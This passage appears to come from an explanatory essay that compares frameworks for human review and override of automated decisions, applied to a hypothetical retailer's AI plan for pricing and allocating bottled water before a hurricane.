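Mueller and Kupp (2026), in *From ABACUS harms to ROBOTS benefits*, propose a framework for judging any use of AI by the people it helps and harms. They published it through ESCP Business School. Managers score six kinds of harm, such as bias, surveillance and widening social divides, and six matching kinds of benefit. They keep the two sets of scores separate, because a system can do a lot of good and a lot of harm at once. The scores then lead to one of these actions:

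| Level of harm | Low benefit | High benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Stop | Stop |
| Safeguards can make it tolerable | Improve or park | Safeguard |
| Low or already controlled | Deprioritise | Scale up |

Mueller and Kupp's main example is Transport for London, which ran a year-long trial of AI on camera feeds at Willesden Green station. The software treated raised arms as a sign of aggression and flagged a man who was hanging a poster. They recommend judging each use separately. Warning staff that someone is too close to the platform edge may be worth expanding, while using the same cameras to catch fare dodgers needs strict safeguards.

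The planner can likewise consider the price and the allocation separately. Harm is especially likely to be unacceptable if it is severe or irreversible and falls on vulnerable people who haven't agreed to it. Leaving 80% of the district's need unmet could fit this description, so she should stop and redesign that part of the plan. If the mains are likely to keep working, or residents have time to fill containers, the harm is smaller and safeguards may be enough.

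The $40,000 of extra profit doesn't count as a benefit by itself, because the six kinds are all benefits to people and society. Mueller and Kupp do count the fares that Transport for London could recover, because the money helps fund a network for everyone. By the same reasoning, the retailer's profit would count if it paid for more water.

A planner shouldn't decide alone how much harm is acceptable. Mueller and Kupp want senior managers, lawyers, users and representatives of the people affected to help set that limit. This group can't do so in an hour, so the company has to convene it before hurricane season. The framework is untested. The paper is an unrefereed draft, Mueller and Kupp scored the London example themselves from public information, and nobody yet knows whether two planners would give the same plan similar scores.

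Rahwan would involve a much wider group. He calls his approach "society in the loop" and summarises it as a human in the loop plus a social contract. Society has to agree on how to trade one value against another and how to distribute the benefits and burdens. Somebody must then translate the agreement into terms engineers can use, and check whether the software complies.

Rahwan compares this to setting a speed limit. A limit of zero would prevent accidents but make driving useless, so regulators look for a balance that society accepts and adjust it as they learn. A city could similarly agree in spring that water prices may rise by at most 10% before a hurricane and that every district must get at least 70% of its estimated need. The planner could then see within minutes that the plan breaks both rules. If the city has no such agreement, Rahwan's framework gives her almost no help in the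 next hour.

The public may also agree to something unfair. If most voters live outside the poorest district, they could approve sending it 500 cases. Rahwan's social contract therefore includes fundamental rights that the software must respect, and a minimum supply of water could be one of them. His proposal is conceptual. He and his colleagues collected more than 30 million decisions about driverless-car dilemmas in an online survey. This shows that researchers can gather opinions on a large scale, but not that a company would follow them.

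### Who may stop the plan, and for how long?

Mushkani (2025), in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, sets out the most detailed procedure. He designed it for traffic signals, power grids and heating in public buildings, so a retailer would have to adopt it voluntarily and agree on a role for the city. There are three levels of intervention:

- An operator may stop the system for up to four hours if there is an immediate risk to safety or to the system itself.
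- A city official may pause it for up to 72 hours if measures of fairness, accessibility or service cross agreed thresholds.
- A civic board with community representatives may impose a hold of up to 30 days if the harm is serious, persistent or systemic.

Any resident can request an intervention, but the request doesn't stop the system by itself. During an intervention, the system switches to a fallback that engineers tested in advance. For the retailer, the fallback could be a price of $5, a limit of two cases per customer, and deliveries that meet the same percentage of need in each district.

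To decide whether a plan is unfair enough to pause, Mushkani divides the rate of harm in one group by the rate in everyone else. Applied to the water, this disparity ratio is

D = (unmet need in the district ÷ total need there) ÷ (unmet need elsewhere ÷ total need there)

where the second "there" refers to the rest of the city. The system's plan leaves 80% of the need unmet in the district and 5% elsewhere, so D is 16. Mushkani's illustrative threshold is 1.2, and the district would have to get at least 1,924 cases to bring D below it.

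Crossing this threshold gives the city official the power to pause the plan. The planner can act first because Mushkani lets operators intervene on incomplete evidence when immediate harm is plausible. If she stops the plan at three, the official has until seven to take over. The 72-hour pause would then end more than a day after the hurricane arrives.

The ratio can stay low despite serious unfairness when almost everyone is short of water. If the city needed 100,000 cases instead of 12,500, with a fifth of the need still in the poorest district, the system's plan would leave 97.5% of the need unmet there and 88.1% elsewhere. D would be 1.1, too low to trigger a pause, although the rest of the city would get nearly five times as much water relative to its need.

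D also depends on whether the retailer measures water delivered or water people take home. Suppose the planner sends the district 2,000 cases but keeps the price at $9, and residents can afford only 1,000. D is 1 if the retailer counts deliveries, but 3 if it counts what people take home, because 60% of the need is then unmet in the district and 20% elsewhere. Correcting the allocation without considering the price would leave much of the problem in place.

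Mushkani offers a proof that if a fallback keeps D within the threshold at every step, D will also stay within it over the whole period. This holds if the two groups' needs rise and fall together, but it can fail if they don't. Suppose people in the rest of the city stock up early, while many in the poorest district have to wait for payday:

| | Need in the district | Need elsewhere | Share of need unmet, in both places |
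|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 500 | 8,000 | 0% |
| Second day | 2,000 | 2,000 | 62.5% |
| Both days | 2,500 | 10,000 | 50% in the district, 12.5% elsewhere |

The retailer treats both groups equally each day, but D is 4 over the two days. To prevent this, the retailer would have to set aside some of the district's water on the first day.

Mushkani tested the method in simulations. In one, a power company had to cut 76.5 megawatt-hours of supply, and the fallback reduced the cut to customers with medical or accessibility needs from 49.7 megawatt-hours to 14.2. In another, pedestrians' median wait at crossings fell from 90 seconds to 56, while the average vehicle delay rose by 6 seconds.

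These results are weaker evidence than they look. The power company's original software used cost weights that disadvantaged the vulnerable customers, so many other ways of sharing the cuts would have been an improvement. The data were synthetic, and no real official or civic board made any decisions. The simulations show that a good fallback can reduce harm, but not that people would use the right to override well. Mushkani acknowledges that real systems would need safeguards against strategic overrides.

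### The five frameworks side by side

| Framework | Who decides | What triggers action | How it weighs profit against harm | How the intervention ends | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner's sorting | A person, if the risk is high | The company's classification of the decision | The company defines the outcome it wants | No set end | Surveys of managers, but no test of the sorting |
| Cohen and colleagues | Managers | Conditions that don't fit the model | Managers balance several objectives within explicit constraints | No set end | A review of research, with no procedure to test |
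| Mueller and Kupp | Managers, within a limit set with the people affected | Regular reviews, changes to the system, harm or near misses | No benefit justifies unacceptable harm | A redesign makes the harm acceptable | One example, scored by the authors |
| Rahwan | The public sets the terms and an operator applies them | A breach of the terms | The public negotiates the trade-offs | As the terms provide | A conceptual proposal |
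| Mushkani | An operator, a city official or a civic board | A crossed threshold or immediate danger | Thresholds limit harm, whatever the profit | Within 4 hours, 72 hours or 30 days | Simulations with synthetic data |

None of the five frameworks supports letting the plan take effect unread, but they differ on what may replace it. Suppose the planner proposes a compromise that sends 1,800 cases to the district and charges $6, meeting 72% of the need there and 82% elsewhere. Cohen and colleagues' approach would allow it as a reasonable balance between objectives. Mueller and Kupp's would allow it if the remaining harm is tolerable. The compromise would meet the 70% minimum in the invented city agreement but exceed the 10% limit on price rises. Under Mushkani's method, D would be 1.56, still above the threshold, even though the district would get more than three times as much water as the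 system proposed.

The planner also invented this compromise in the past half hour, and Mushkani allows only fallbacks that engineers have already tested. An untested plan can fail in ways she hasn't thought of, for example by sending lorries to a store that has nobody to unload them. But a strict rule would leave her with no alternative if the company had never prepared one, or if its only fallback was last week's plan. Cohen and colleagues' emphasis on exceptions is more useful then. A reasonable policy would let her improvise when she can easily reverse the change, and require a tested fallback for anything larger.

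The retailer may object to letting a civic board control its prices and stock. If the board can hold prices down for 30 days, the company has less reason to store extra water before hurricane season, though this objection is weaker for a pause of a few days. However, a company that decides alone is weighing its own profit against harm to people who have no say. Giving those people a say makes the frameworks that involve the public slower, so they can help in an emergency only if the public has settled the terms beforehand.

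### If the planner can't reach a superior

By half past two, the planner has called two superiors and reached neither. The system's plan and the equal-share plan both send at least 500 cases to the district and at least 8,000 elsewhere, so they differ only on the other 1,500. She can dispatch the 8,500 cases the plans agree on, keep the rest at the depot for now and leave the price at $5.

If the shops sell 2,000 cases before someone decides that $9 was right, the company will have given up $8,000. If the company raises the price and that turns out to be wrong, it can refund customers who paid, but it can't easily help those who left without water. A limit of two cases per customer would stop the first shoppers from clearing the shelves. Holding back the 1,500 cases means drivers will need another trip, and the roads may get worse. She should therefore set a deadline, such as noon the next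 day, after which the cases go to the district unless a superior decides otherwise. By then the rest of the city will have 80% of what it needs.

Mushkani's four-hour limit is a problem here because the stop expires if no official takes over by seven, and he doesn't specify what happens next. As with the strawberry pause, the company could keep the fallback in place until someone with authority reviews it. MHL News reports that Gartner recommends protocols for rapid human intervention when autonomous decisions fail, and such a protocol should name a deputy who will be available by phone. Under Rahwan's kind of agreement, the planner wouldn't need to reach anyone, because she would only be applying terms the public had already accepted.

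Software could provide a second check on the plan, though it couldn't take responsibility for the decision. Cohen and colleagues describe systems in which one AI program proposes actions and another evaluates them against explicit criteria. The second program could flag that the plan meets only 20% of the district's need, but only if someone had set it to compare deliveries with need.

The planner also risks being blamed personally. Cohen and colleagues cite experiments by Nikpayam and others in which managers were more likely to blame people for rejecting AI advice, even when the rejection was correct. The company should therefore promise beforehand not to penalise the planner for a temporary hold.

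### If the higher price would bring in more water

Now suppose an inland supplier can deliver another 2,500 cases before the storm, enough to meet the whole city's need, but charges $8 a case. At a retail price of $5, the company would lose $3 on each extra case, so software that maximises profit wouldn't order them. At $9, the company would make $1 on each, so the price rise would bring in more water.

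But the company doesn't need to charge $9 to supply the extra water. Selling the extra water at $5 would lose it $7,500 in total. That is 60 cents for each of the 12,500 cases, so a price of $5.60 would cover the loss and leave the company its usual profit of $10,000. At $9, customers would pay $42,500 more in total than at $5.60. The argument for a large increase is stronger if the water is harder to get. If the supplier charged $20 a case, the company would have to charge $8 to keep its usual profit.

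The planner should therefore ask the supplier for a price before accepting or rejecting the increase. She also needs to decide where the extra cases will go, because the system may send them to the stores where most people can pay $9. Mueller and Kupp don't accept that a larger benefit permits greater harm, so more water for the rest of the city wouldn't justify leaving the district short. If the district gets its 2,500 cases at a price people can pay, the harm falls and the plan may become acceptable.

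Some residents may struggle to pay even $5.60. The company could keep the price at $5 in the poorest district and charge $5.75 elsewhere, which would raise the same $7,500. Few customers from other districts would drive over to save $1.50 on two cases of water. If the price elsewhere were $9, many more would, and the district's residents could find the shelves empty.
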